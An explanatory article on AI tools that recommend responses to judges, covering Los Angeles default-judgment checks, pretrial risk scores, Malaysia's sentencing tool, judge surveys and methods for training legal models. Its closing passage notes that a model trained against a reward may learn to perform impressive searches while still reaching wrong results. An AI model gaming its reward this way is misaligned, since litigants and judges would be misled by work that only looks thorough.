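# AI tools that recommend responses to judges, and how the judge stays responsible for the decision

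## What the tools do and where courts use them

Some courts use or test software that reads a case, flags an issue and proposes a response. A judge (used here for any officer with legal power to decide, including magistrates and tribunal members) then makes the decision and signs it. The software ranges from statistical formulas that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date to language models (AI systems trained on text), which can summarise a file, answer questions about it and draft a ruling. Courts that adopt these tools say the decision is still the judge's own, but whether that is true in practice depends on what the judge does between receiving the proposal and signing the order.

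### One case in five steps

Suppose a company that buys unpaid debts sues a man in Los Angeles over an old credit-card balance, and he never replies. The company asks for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour because the other side did not respond. California law requires the file to include at least one declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, from someone with personal knowledge of the account records. The software flags that this file has none and proposes that the court refuse the request, and a judge decides whether to refuse it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) lists the declaration among seven requirements that the Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews in such cases.

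The work divides into five steps.

1. Detect the issue. The software compares the file with a list of requirements and finds no sworn declaration. Its notice to the court is a flag.
2. Look up the protocol. A response protocol is a written rule or guide that pairs each issue with the response that normally follows. It might prescribe refusal for a missing declaration, a smaller award where the company now asks for more than it first claimed, and a chance to amend where an address lacks support.
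3. Recommend. The software applies the protocol to this file and proposes refusal.
4. Decide. The judge checks the flag, considers whether the normal response suits the case, and grants or refuses the request.
5. Record. The court keeps the recommendation, the decision and, where the two differ, the reason.

It helps to distinguish the software, the protocol and the judge's review because a bad order can start at any of them. The software may misread a scanned page, the protocol may prescribe refusal where a chance to amend would have been fairer, or the judge may sign without checking the draft. The defendant or the company sees the same order in each case, but the court would have to correct a different fault.

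Few tools cover the whole sequence. For instance, the assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for the Los Angeles court gives a finding on each requirement, but staff attorneys and judges work out what should happen to the request.

### A score, a checklist or a draft

What actually reaches the judge differs a good deal from tool to tool, and so does the work that remains.

A risk assessment instrument scores how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Judges see these scores when deciding on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. According to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American example, adds up nine factors, with weights that appear to come from a standard regression rounded to whole numbers. Models of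 this type produce a probability, and someone has to decide where "high risk" begins. The data cannot settle whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high, because that is a value choice, and a judge who sees only the label is relying on someone else's choice. A court can then attach a suggested response to each risk band, such as release without conditions for the lowest. The judge still has to consider what the formula omits, such as remorse shown in the courtroom, and weigh aims like deterrence and retribution, which a forecast does not address.

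A checklist tool gives a finding on each legal requirement. The Los Angeles assistant marks each one "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cites passages in the file that a reviewer can open. The judge has to confirm the finding, decide what follows from it, and notice any problem that isn't on the list. A finding that a document is missing is harder to confirm, because there is no passage to link to and the reviewer has to go through the file.

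A language model can write a memo or an entire draft ruling. Learned Hand, a product that half a dozen Los Angeles civil judges are testing, does both, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The output presents the issue, the rule and the outcome together in continuous prose, and there may be no separate protocol for the judge to consult. The judge has to check that the cited authorities exist and support the point, that the facts match the record, and that the outcome is right. The judge also has to check whether the draft omits an argument, which is probably the hardest part because nothing in the text marks the omission.

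Whether drafting software recommends an outcome depends partly on when the judge uses it. Three judges who use AI for drafting told Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, that they ask for a text only after they have decided. In that case the software doesn't recommend an outcome, but it does if a judge asks it for a tentative ruling before forming a view.

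These differences also mean that evidence about one kind of tool may not apply to another. Anyone can check a missing declaration against the file, but researchers can only test a 35% risk score over many people, because a single defendant will either reoffend or not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of a ruling is intrinsically difficult to measure. They also find that judges often depart from risk scores, but this is weak evidence about whether a judge would rewrite a fluent ten-page draft.

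### Terms for what can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence for it warrants. A judge shows it when she refuses the debt request because the screen shows "Not Satisfied", without opening the file. Often this does no harm because the suggestion was correct. Over-reliance is the harmful version, in which a person accepts a wrong recommendation on a question they would have answered correctly alone. A judge over-relies if the software misses a declaration buried among the exhibits and she refuses a valid request that she would have granted after reading the file herself.

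Its counterpart is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a correct recommendation on a question the person would have got wrong alone. For example, the software finds a payment date showing that a debt is too old to sue on, and a judge who had missed the date refuses to enter judgment. By this definition a judge can rely appropriately on the software without reading anything, so good accuracy figures cannot show whether the judge made the decision.

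An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, as when the judge finds the declaration on page 40 and grants the request against the software's advice. Judges who override often may be correcting the tool's errors or adding their own, so a high override rate is not by itself a good or bad sign. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence on when each happens.

The base rate is how common a defect or outcome is among all cases. When Worledge and colleagues audited Los Angeles debt cases, 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether. Software that never flagged anything would be right about such defects 96% of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss every defective case.

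Precision is the share of flagged items that are defective, and recall is the share of defective items that the tool flags. Suppose 40 of 1,000 debt requests are defective, and the software flags 60 requests, including 30 of the defective ones. Its precision is 30 out of 60, or 50%, so a judge would look for a defect that isn't there in half the flagged requests. Its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%, so a judge who read only the flagged files would miss ten defective requests. The software has made 40 mistakes in 1,000 requests, so its accuracy is 96%, the same as that of software that flags nothing.

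### How far use has spread

The best figures on AI use by American federal judges come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey run from Northwestern University. The researchers listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and randomly selected 502, about 29% of each group. They emailed the questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) replied. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate, at 33.7%, while only six appeals judges answered. Linna says in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use used a random sample.

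More than 60% of the respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily, while 38.4% had never used any of them. The answers are slightly inconsistent. On a later question about what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly.

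Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Uses closer to the decision were rare. Of the 110 judges who responded, five (4.5%) said they used AI to inform decisions, two (1.8%) to make decisions, and two (1.8%) to draft documents filed in cases. Respondents reported somewhat more use by others in their chambers (39.8% for legal research), though several did not know what their clerks did. A third permitted AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. Asked about training, 45.5% said their court administration had provided none.

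These figures measure federal judges' contact with AI products, so they cannot show how often a judge receives a recommendation or follows one. The twelve tools were chatbots and legal research products; none was a risk assessment instrument or default-judgment checklist. The researchers did not ask whether a tool had proposed an outcome or whether the judge had already reached one, so "inform decisions" could cover anything from checking a date to suggesting a ruling. The margin of error is about nine percentage points for an answer that half the judges gave, which accounts only for chance. If judges interested in AI were more likely to reply, the true figures are lower. The survey also left out state courts, where most American judges sit and where Learned Hand has most of its known users.

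The way judges are selected for a study can greatly affect how much AI use it finds. Every judge in a National Center for State Courts report used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, but the center had sought out early adopters.

Brazilian courts appear to use AI much more heavily, and closer to the ruling. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers the country's judiciary, counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals*, one Brazilian system, VICTOR, filters appeals by whether they meet the constitutional threshold for the Supreme Court, before a judge takes up the case.

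The council has also sent questionnaires to 1,041 judges. Veja's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* reports that 84% use AI at work, compared with 13.3% in 2024, and that 67.3% of the users have it draft case documents. Almost all the judges, 97.1%, said that they always review the output. This figure is self-reported, and "review" can mean anything from checking every citation to glancing at the last paragraph. Outsiders have little means of checking, since 62.1% of the users never disclose in their documents that they used AI.

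### The case for the tools, and the worry

The case for the tools starts with volume. The Los Angeles court sends as many as 30,000 debt-collection default requests a year to its staff for manual review. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's attorneys have about four minutes for each, in which to verify more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages some 55 pages. Defects get through. In 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the audit team found that 4% should have failed outright, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed amendment first. More reviewers would help, as the team accepts, but the number of filings is rising. Brazil's backlog is of another order, with 83 million pending cases for about 19,000 judges by Veja's count. There is also the matter of consistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that fatigue or a defendant's demeanour can sway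 a human prediction, while a formula treats the same recorded facts in the same way every time. (It will also repeat the same mistake every time, if somebody has built one in.)

A judge might sign what the software proposes without having judged the case. A Los Angeles judge outside the Learned Hand pilot told the Los Angeles Times that a machine's tentative ruling becomes "your reference point" even for a judge who does not adopt it. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, thinks a law clerk's draft has the same effect, which would make the problem older than AI. The court's spokesman takes the comparison as reassuring, because judges have long had help with drafting and have still made the decisions themselves. Wu recounts that in 2025 two federal judges issued documents with citations to nonexistent cases and invented quotations, which the judges attributed to an intern and a clerk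 using AI. Attorneys in the two cases caught the errors, but a debt case like the one above usually has no attorney on the other side to do so, because defendants respond to only 6% of the debt-collection suits filed in Los Angeles. If the software misses a defect in such a case and the judge does not check, the judgment will most likely stand.

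## Choosing the issues and writing the response protocol

Before anyone builds the software, a court has to choose which issues to look for and write down the normal response to each. In the debt case, somebody had to decide that a missing declaration matters, and that the court should normally refuse the request rather than ask the company to send one.

### Which issues are suitable

The most suitable issues are those where an answer is quicker to check than to find. A reviewer might search fifty pages for the date of a debtor's last payment, but if the software cites the page, she can read the date there in seconds. Worledge and colleagues recommend looking for such tasks because, in their trial with law students, the largest time savings came on requirements that involved searching the evidence for a particular fact.

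It also helps if the law sets a test. A company that buys debts in California has four years from the last payment to sue, so a reviewer who has confirmed the dates of the last payment and the lawsuit can tell whether the company sued in time.

To confirm that a witness is lying, a judge would have to hear the witness herself, which means repeating the whole task rather than checking a page. Proportionality is difficult for another reason: the law may list the interests to weigh without setting how much each one counts. Sentencing has both problems. The statute usually sets a range, and nothing in the file proves that ten months is right and twelve is wrong. Software could still check the limits of such a decision, for instance whether a proposed sentence exceeds the legal maximum.

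Contradictions inside a draft are also quick to check. The US Social Security Administration developed software called Insight that reads draft disability decisions and flags possible defects. For example, a draft might find that a claimant can do a job that demands more than the draft says the claimant can manage. A judge can confirm the contradiction by comparing two passages. But a consistent draft can still misread the medical evidence, so the decision isn't necessarily right if Insight flags nothing.

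Courts should also consider the stakes. The National Center for State Courts sorts AI uses by their potential to violate constitutional rights. In the R Street Institute's summary, drafting opinions carries moderate risk, sentencing recommendations carry high risk, and automated decisions about incarceration are unacceptable. The stakes are separate from how easily a judge can check the answer. A judge can easily check whether a debt is too old to sue on, but if nobody does, a person may have wages taken to pay it.

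### The Los Angeles requirements

Most of the Los Angeles list came from California statutes, but a team had to turn it into questions that a reader could answer from a file. A practising lawyer led the work, supervised by a law professor, and the court's judges and research attorneys helped revise the instructions several times. The list reflects what the court reviewed as of September 2025.

| Requirement | What the file must show | Response if it does not |
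|---|---|---|
| Request matches complaint | The company asks for no more than it originally claimed | Reduce the award |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract, or a monthly statement recording a purchase, payment or balance transfer | Amend |
| Sworn declaration | A declaration under penalty of perjury from someone with personal knowledge of the records | Reject |
| Charge-off balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote the debt off, with sworn evidence | Amend |
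| Last payment and time limit | The date, sworn evidence for it, and a lawsuit within four years | Reject if too late, otherwise amend |
| Debtor's address | The last address the lender knew, with sworn evidence | Amend |
| Chain of title | Every later buyer of the debt, with sworn evidence of ownership | Reject if the evidence is missing |

Each requirement has sub-requirements, and a file must meet all of them to meet the requirement. For the last payment, a reader checks whether the complaint gives a date, whether sworn evidence supports it, and whether the company sued in time. The right response depends on which check failed. If the company only left out the date, it can add it in an amended complaint, but if the debt is too old, amending the complaint can't fix the problem.

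Worledge and colleagues classified what they found in past cases by the three grades of defect (reject, reduce, amend). The assistant shows only whether a file satisfies each requirement, but a court could adopt the grades as a response protocol with little change.

Judges might still disagree about some of the entries. The team describes an amendable defect as one the company can fix without additional evidence, but the category also includes a balance or an address that no sworn evidence supports. One judge might invite a better declaration, while another might think the court should refuse the request if the company can't prove the balance. The team's grading is reasonable, but a court that adopts it is choosing how many chances to give the company.

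### Why the team wrote new labels

If a court trained software on its past rulings instead of writing a protocol, the software could repeat the court's mistakes. In the Los Angeles audit, the team drew 200 debt cases from 2023 and 2024, half from requests for default judgment and half from judgments granted, and kept 188 after exclusions. The court had granted judgment in all 188. Software trained to reproduce those outcomes would have learned to grant judgment in every case, including those the audit found defective.

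Half of the sample consisted of 92 requests. The court refused none of them on any of the seven grounds, although the team found that six had a defect serious enough for rejection.

Worledge and colleagues explain that shortages of time and staff may have distorted the court's historical decisions, and that software trained on them could amplify any bias they contained. So the team wrote new labels, the answers it would use to judge both the court and the software. Three law students separately answered for each file using the agreed instructions, and the majority answer became the label. Students spent an average of 14.1 minutes on a case, far longer than the court's attorneys have.

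Past rulings have some value because judges sometimes know things that a checklist leaves out. A judge may have let a faulty address pass on purpose, thinking that an amended complaint would waste everyone's time and change nothing. The audit compares outcomes with the instructions, so it would count this as an error. Deliberate choices like this may explain some of the 32% of cases that the audit marked as needing amendment, though that explanation is much less plausible when the debt was too old to sue on.

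### What moderate agreement means

The students didn't always agree with each other. On the charge-off balance they gave the same answer 92% of the time, which sounds high, but most files pass this requirement, so two people who ticked "Satisfied" almost every time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The team reports a kappa of 0.50 for the charge-off balance, which implies that chance alone would produce about 84% agreement. The students exceeded that by 8 percentage points out of a possible 16. Kappa was 0.60 for the last payment and time limit, 0.61 for the match between request and complaint, 0.65 for the chain of title and 0.77 for the address. The team couldn't calculate it for the other two requirements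 because the students passed every file.

By the usual convention these values show moderate to substantial agreement, but the "correct" answer is still sometimes a two-to-one vote. If a judge departs from the software on such a file, a test that uses the majority label will record an error, even though one of the three trained readers may have agreed with her. Taking a majority reduces the effect of one student's carelessness, but it hides the problem if the instruction is ambiguous. A court should look at the split files to find out whether carelessness or ambiguity caused the disagreement. If the instruction is ambiguous, the court could rewrite it or have the software show the evidence without recommending a response.

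Kappa also doesn't measure agreement on the response. The students decided whether a file met each requirement, and the team decided separately which defects lead to rejection or amendment. Nobody measured whether several judges, given the same defect, would choose the same response. A court that wants a response protocol should test this before it builds anything, since the test needs only a few judges and some old files.

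### When to flag a doubtful file

Some files will remain doubtful, and the court has to decide how much doubt justifies a flag. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a file is defective. Let C_false be the cost of a needless check and C_miss the cost of missing a real defect. Flagging the file has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the check is wasted if the file is sound. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper option when

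p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a defect is nine times as bad as a needless check, a file is worth flagging when its chance of a defect is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose 100 files each have a 10% chance of a defect. Flagging them all leads to 90 needless checks on average. Flagging none misses ten defects on average, which is as bad as 90 needless checks.

The number nine is a value choice, like the cut-off for a "high risk" score. A needless check takes minutes, mostly of court staff's time, while a missed defect mainly harms the defendant. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and if a miss were 99 times worse, it would be 1%. The court may also want different thresholds for different issues, since suing too late is more serious than a faulty address. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi raise a similar question about risk scores, where a court might set a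 lower threshold for violent crimes and accept more false alarms.

The formula requires accurate probabilities, meaning that about one in ten files scored at 10% are defective. It also treats the harm from a needless check as fixed, but reviewers who open one sound file after another may start to dismiss flags, which would make each additional false flag more harmful than the last.

Software that answers only "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" has a threshold too, although nobody may have written it down. Worledge and colleagues had to decide how to treat the few answers that students marked "Unclear". They counted these as defects when they evaluated the assistant, because they wanted it to flag anything that needed a closer look, but left them out when counting the court's past errors, so as not to overstate the number. Both decisions are sensible, and they differ because a mistake would have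 different consequences in each case.

### A protocol that a local committee writes

The requirement for a declaration suggests how to respond when one is missing, but a risk score doesn't suggest a response. The Public Safety Assessment gives a defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest, and it may add a flag for violence. Somebody still has to decide what a judge should do when the scores are, for example, 4 and 3.

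Each jurisdiction is supposed to write a Release Conditions Matrix. A grid matches the two scores to a release level, and a table lists the conditions for each level, such as court-date reminders or monthly check-ins. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores and looks up the matching entries in the local matrix, but local people write those entries.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an American initiative that supports users of the assessment, explains the process in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. A policy team normally includes judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys, police, and jail and victim services staff. Members imagine a typical person with each pair of scores and agree on the release level they would usually want. The full team approves the result.

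At first the team has to write the protocol without knowing the local success rate for each score. In the places where researchers developed the assessment, people with the lowest score on both scales had a success rate of roughly 90%. A new jurisdiction learns its own rate only by using the assessment and analysing the outcomes. According to APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), a jurisdiction should validate the assessment before using it or, if it can't, after one year of use.

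The response needs its own evidence, because a good forecast can still lead to a useless condition. APPR reports that reminders can improve court appearance by about 30 to 50%. The evidence for monitoring is mixed, and two studies found it had no effect on low-risk people or made their results worse. A team that assigned monitoring to everyone would waste money and might cause some of the failures it wanted to prevent.

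APPR also rules out detention and money bail as responses. Whether a court may detain someone is a legal question that a judge should decide after a hearing, so she should use the matrix only after she has decided on release. Local practice doesn't always limit the matrix to release. The Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024) presents the local matrix as an aid to decisions about both detention and release, although it adds that judges continue to make those decisions.

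Local teams also have to plan for cases where the scores are a poor guide. A person with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent crime will score very low, and the grid alone might recommend release with hardly any conditions. Many teams therefore add guidance for serious charges. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a violence flag raises the defendant's risk level by one. APPR advises teams to limit such exceptions, because decisions become inconsistent when a matrix has too many.

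### A protocol drawn from past sentences

The courts of Sabah and Sarawak, two Malaysian states on Borneo, used the approach that the Los Angeles team avoided. Their sentencing tool, built by the state-owned firm Sarawak Information Systems, bases its recommendations on earlier sentences. According to GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, the courts began with drug possession in Sabah and with rape and sexual assault in Sarawak because they had a lot of data on these offences. More data makes it easier for software to find a pattern, but not for a magistrate to check whether a recommended sentence of ten months is right.

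The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the version of the sentencing tool that courts in Peninsular Malaysia began introducing in 2021. A judge or magistrate enters details including the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity of drugs. The tool then proposes a sentencing range based on comparable cases. Because it learns from past cases, such a tool can recommend longer or shorter sentences for unmarried offenders without anybody having proposed that rule, whereas a person writing a protocol by hand would have to state the rule openly and defend it.

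Developers can remove an input. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that Sarawak Information Systems removed race. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank cited in the article, considered this valuable but insufficient. It also thought the training data, from 2014 to 2019, was somewhat limited.

Magistrates have treated the recommendations as advisory. On the first day, in February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu followed one and exceeded another. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* reports that she jailed one man for nine months, as the tool had recommended. SoyaCincau (2020) reports that the tool recommended ten months for Denis Modili, who had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and that she imposed twelve. Her reason was deterrence. The High Court later reduced his sentence without explaining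 why, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice.

The institute summarises two later rulings. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan upheld a ten-month sentence that the tool had recommended for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine. The defendant had argued that the sentence was excessive, but the court said the magistrate had applied the sentencing principles and taken the relevant considerations into account. That is a reason to trust the magistrate's work, but it doesn't show whether the tool's recommendation was good.

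Chandran reports the only overall departure rate, which comes from the Khazanah institute. Judges in the two states departed from the recommendation in about two thirds of the cases analysed. Some reduced the recommended sentence because of mitigating factors, and others raised it because they thought it too weak a deterrent. Chandran doesn't give the number of cases or say how large the departures were. She also writes that the judge followed the recommendation for a client of the lawyer Hamid Ismail. If she means Modili, whom Ismail defended, her account conflicts with the others. Still, if judges reject a proposed response twice as often as they accept it, it is hard to call it the normal response.

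### Who may approve and change the protocol

The judges who will use a protocol should approve it, because it affects the outcome of their cases. They should also approve any later change that affects what happens to people, such as turning "amend" into "reject" or moving the threshold for a flag, and the date and reason should be recorded. An engineer can fix a misread scan without asking anyone.

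People affected by the decisions should have a say in the protocol too. APPR includes defence attorneys on its policy teams. Worledge and colleagues list judges, court attorneys, AI researchers and legal experts among their contributors, but name nobody who represents debtors or debt buyers. When courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the sentencing tool for 20 types of crime, Malaysia's Bar Council told Chandran that it had received no guidelines and that criminal lawyers had no chance to give feedback. The tool's recommendations were based on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, so magistrates in the capital received a standard set by courts elsewhere.

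People also need to see a protocol before they can object to it. At the launch in Borneo, Chief Judge David Wong promised to disclose the algorithm, according to The Sun's *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences*. But Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise about its basic components from what the judgment in Modili's case disclosed.

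Some lawyers object that any such protocol, however carefully a court approves it, threatens judicial independence because a judge should decide on the law and the evidence before her, not on a committee's preferences. Ismail made a version of this argument in Modili's case. New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) quotes him as saying that the court should confine itself to the materials before it, and that he feared the tool might affect the court's thinking. He also argued that using the tool breached the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment. Wong answered that a court would have to test any new tool to determine whether it was constitutional.

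Supporters reply that the protocol doesn't bind anyone. The Chief Registrar's office said the Malaysian tool serves "only as a quick guide and reference", according to The Star's *AI sentencing guideline to be implemented this month in the peninsula* (2021). APPR avoids the word "recommendations" and calls its conditions "presumptive", meaning that a judge starts from them but may depart from them when she knows more about the person. These replies show that judges aren't formally bound, but Ismail was worried about the tool's influence on them. He told Chandran that the tool "acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its output without question.

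The objection is more serious for some entries than for others. If a statute requires a judge to refuse judgment without a sworn declaration, a software reminder doesn't reduce her independence, because the statute already binds her. A proposed ten-month sentence can limit her independence, because the law leaves that choice to her. It would help if the protocol marked which responses restate binding law and which are only the court's usual practice, so that a judge could see where she is free to do something else.

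Software may also slow down legal change, a concern Worledge and colleagues take from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who calls it technological-legal lock-in. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of out-of-court statements as evidence. If staff check files by hand, the judges can explain the new reading and ask staff to apply it. If software does the first check, someone also has to rewrite the questions and test them again. Until then, the screen will keep showing "Satisfied" for files that don't meet the stricter reading.

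The team has two replies to the concern about lock-in. It built the assistant so that developers can change one requirement with little effect on the rest. It also points out that overworked courts already have little freedom to change, because a stricter hearsay rule, for example, makes manual review slower. A good assistant might give the court enough time to adopt such a rule. Both points are fair, although the team itself calls lock-in an open problem that will take planning and money.

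A release matrix is easier to update than a tool that learns from past sentences. The policy team behind the matrix can change a cell at a meeting, and APPR wants the team to meet regularly and consider lighter conditions where people are succeeding. Charles Hector Fernandez, a Malaysian human rights lawyer, told Chandran that sentences vary with changing times and public opinion. For the tool to reflect such a change, judges would first have to depart from its recommendations often enough to create a new pattern, and its developers would then have to retrain it on sentences that those recommendations had already influenced.

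## Training the system on the protocol and testing it alone

Once a court has a protocol, developers have to make software follow it. They can write the rules as computer code or as plain-language instructions to a language model, give the model a way to look up the law, or train it further. Many systems combine several of these methods. The choice affects how much expert work the court needs at the start and how much it has to redo when the law changes.

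### Rules in code and in words

The four-year limit on debt lawsuits is easy to write as code. If the company sued more than four years after the last payment, the program flags the case. It needs no past cases to learn from and always gives the same answer for the same two dates. If the legislature shortens the limit to three years, a programmer can change one number and rerun the tests.

The difficulty is getting the two dates, which may be on a blurred bank statement. Code also fails in situations its author didn't foresee, such as a complaint that covers two accounts with different payment dates. And somebody has to translate the statute into code. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models could do this, using a notation for obligations, permissions and prohibitions that allows for exceptions. In the most precise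 set-up, 86% of the legal terms the model picked out matched the experts' version. Even the set-up that missed the fewest terms missed about one in six. If a missing term is an exception, the program will apply the rule to people whom the law exempts, so a lawyer has to compare the code with the statute.

A court can give a language model the protocol as written instructions, usually with a few worked examples, a method engineers call few-shot prompting. This leaves the model unchanged, and the court needs only the examples and a small set of files for testing the wording. To update the instructions, the court edits a sentence and tests again. However, the model is not guaranteed to follow the instructions. It may misinterpret an ambiguous phrase, or apply a rule it learned in training instead of the one in the protocol.

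### Looking up the law in force

With retrieval, the software searches a library for the relevant legal text and puts it in the prompt before the model answers. The court needs a complete library and a search component that finds the right passage. To update the system, the court adds the new text with its effective date and keeps the old text for cases that still fall under it.

The search may return the wrong passage. *AUTOLAW* (2025) gives an example that pairs misconduct on a metro with rules about liquor. The model may correctly find no liquor offence and then conclude that the person did nothing unlawful.

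The search may also return the wrong version of the right section. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. In one case from 2014, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court refused because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the current text produced a decision in the sister's favor, but it reached the same result as the court when given the older text.

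To measure the effect of this mistake, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the correct section in either the old or the current version. They graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's rubric. Models given the current version of an amended section scored 0.25 points lower on average, and 0.79 points lower where the section had been repealed. Scores fell by 0.45 points when the amendment changed a rule, but did not fall when it changed only the wording. These averages are small, but they include many cases where the amendment made no difference to the answer. A test that checks only whether the model cited the right section number will miss the error, since the number is often the same in both versions. None of the 53 legal benchmarks the team examined grades a model on the version it used.

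A search tool doesn't always improve a model's answers. In the team's ranking of 33 models, 27 scored higher with the tool than from memory and six scored lower.

### Further training on labelled cases

Developers can also change the model itself through supervised fine-tuning. They show it many files with the correct answers and adjust its internal parameters until it reproduces them. The method needs a large set of reliable answers and can work well for narrow tasks like finding facts. *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on data from 31 Chinese provinces to pick out the legally important elements of a case. It reports gains of more than 40% on some measures, including recall.

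The gains from fine-tuning may not last long, because a better model may do almost as well without it. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) reports an attempt to extract details such as disabilities from court rulings. Fine-tuning raised the score of Meta's Llama 2 from 58.9% to 79.4%, but the much smaller Llama 3 came within about two percentage points of that without fine-tuning.

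The shortage of examples of defects would be a bigger problem for the Los Angeles court than the number of files. Only six of the 204 reviews in the team's test involved a defect in the chain of title. A model trained on files like these could reach 97% accuracy on that requirement by always answering "Satisfied".

When the law changes, old labels become wrong, and experts have to label new cases before the developers can retrain the model. Even the retrained model may still apply the old rule. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three commercial chatbots on Indian contract law. GPT-5.2, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered every question correctly in two categories of older doctrine. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, it scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, and the errors tended to repeat the courts' reasoning from before the amendment.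 Ten cases is a very small sample. The amendment was about eight years old, so the models had probably seen it in training, but decades of older judgments may have outweighed it. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes a similar finding from LawShift, a benchmark built around amended statutes, on which leading models still relied on outdated legal concepts.

Some developers have tried to edit individual facts inside a model instead of retraining it. *AUTOLAW* found that several editing methods severely damaged the model's other abilities, and judged editing unsuitable for detecting legal violations. *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a legal assistant whose developers trained the search component and closed about half of its gap with commercial alternatives. They also tried retraining the model that writes the answers, but concluded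 that this was costly and, because laws change and general models keep improving, unnecessary. For a court whose rules change often, training the search component seems the more sensible use of money.

### Training against a scoring guide

A court may find it easier to say what a good answer contains than to write thousands of complete answers. For the time limit, a scoring guide might give points for finding the last payment date, citing sworn evidence for it, and comparing it correctly with the filing date. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This form of reinforcement learning needs a set of questions, a guide written or checked by experts, and a grader that applies the guide reliably.

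In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) built such a guide for Chinese legal answers. Legal experts combined their own list of requirements with the errors they found in existing models' answers. The guide covers style, legal content and reasoning. A formula scores style by comparing features like legal vocabulary and sentence length with those of real court documents. Another language model scores content, giving marks between 0 and 1 for the parties, the facts, the statutes and the decision, without using a reference answer.

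The guide often gave different answers the same score. Cai and colleagues therefore sorted answers into pairs, one better and one worse, and used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer A a score R(A). The training assumes that

probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the better one, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The reward model can then grade new answers during training.

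On tasks about legal content, using the legal reward model to choose among candidate answers raised the average score from 49.6 to 66.3, but a general-purpose reward model with no special legal training reached 68.0. The legal reward model did better on style, identifying the preferred text 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the general-purpose model. Style is the part of the guide that matters least to a litigant, because an answer can be written like a judgment and still be wrong.

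Other developers combine several kinds of reward. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards for a correct answer, for the right format and for legal validity, with another model grading the validity. In *LegalEvolver* (2026), the software builds its own guide by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same case. The total reward for an attempt is

R = λₒ × outcome + λ_f × format + λ_r × guide score

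where the three λ values set how much each part counts. An attempt that never searches the legal databases gets no guide score. This discourages guessing, but if λ_r is too large, the model may learn to perform impressive searches and still reach the wrong result.

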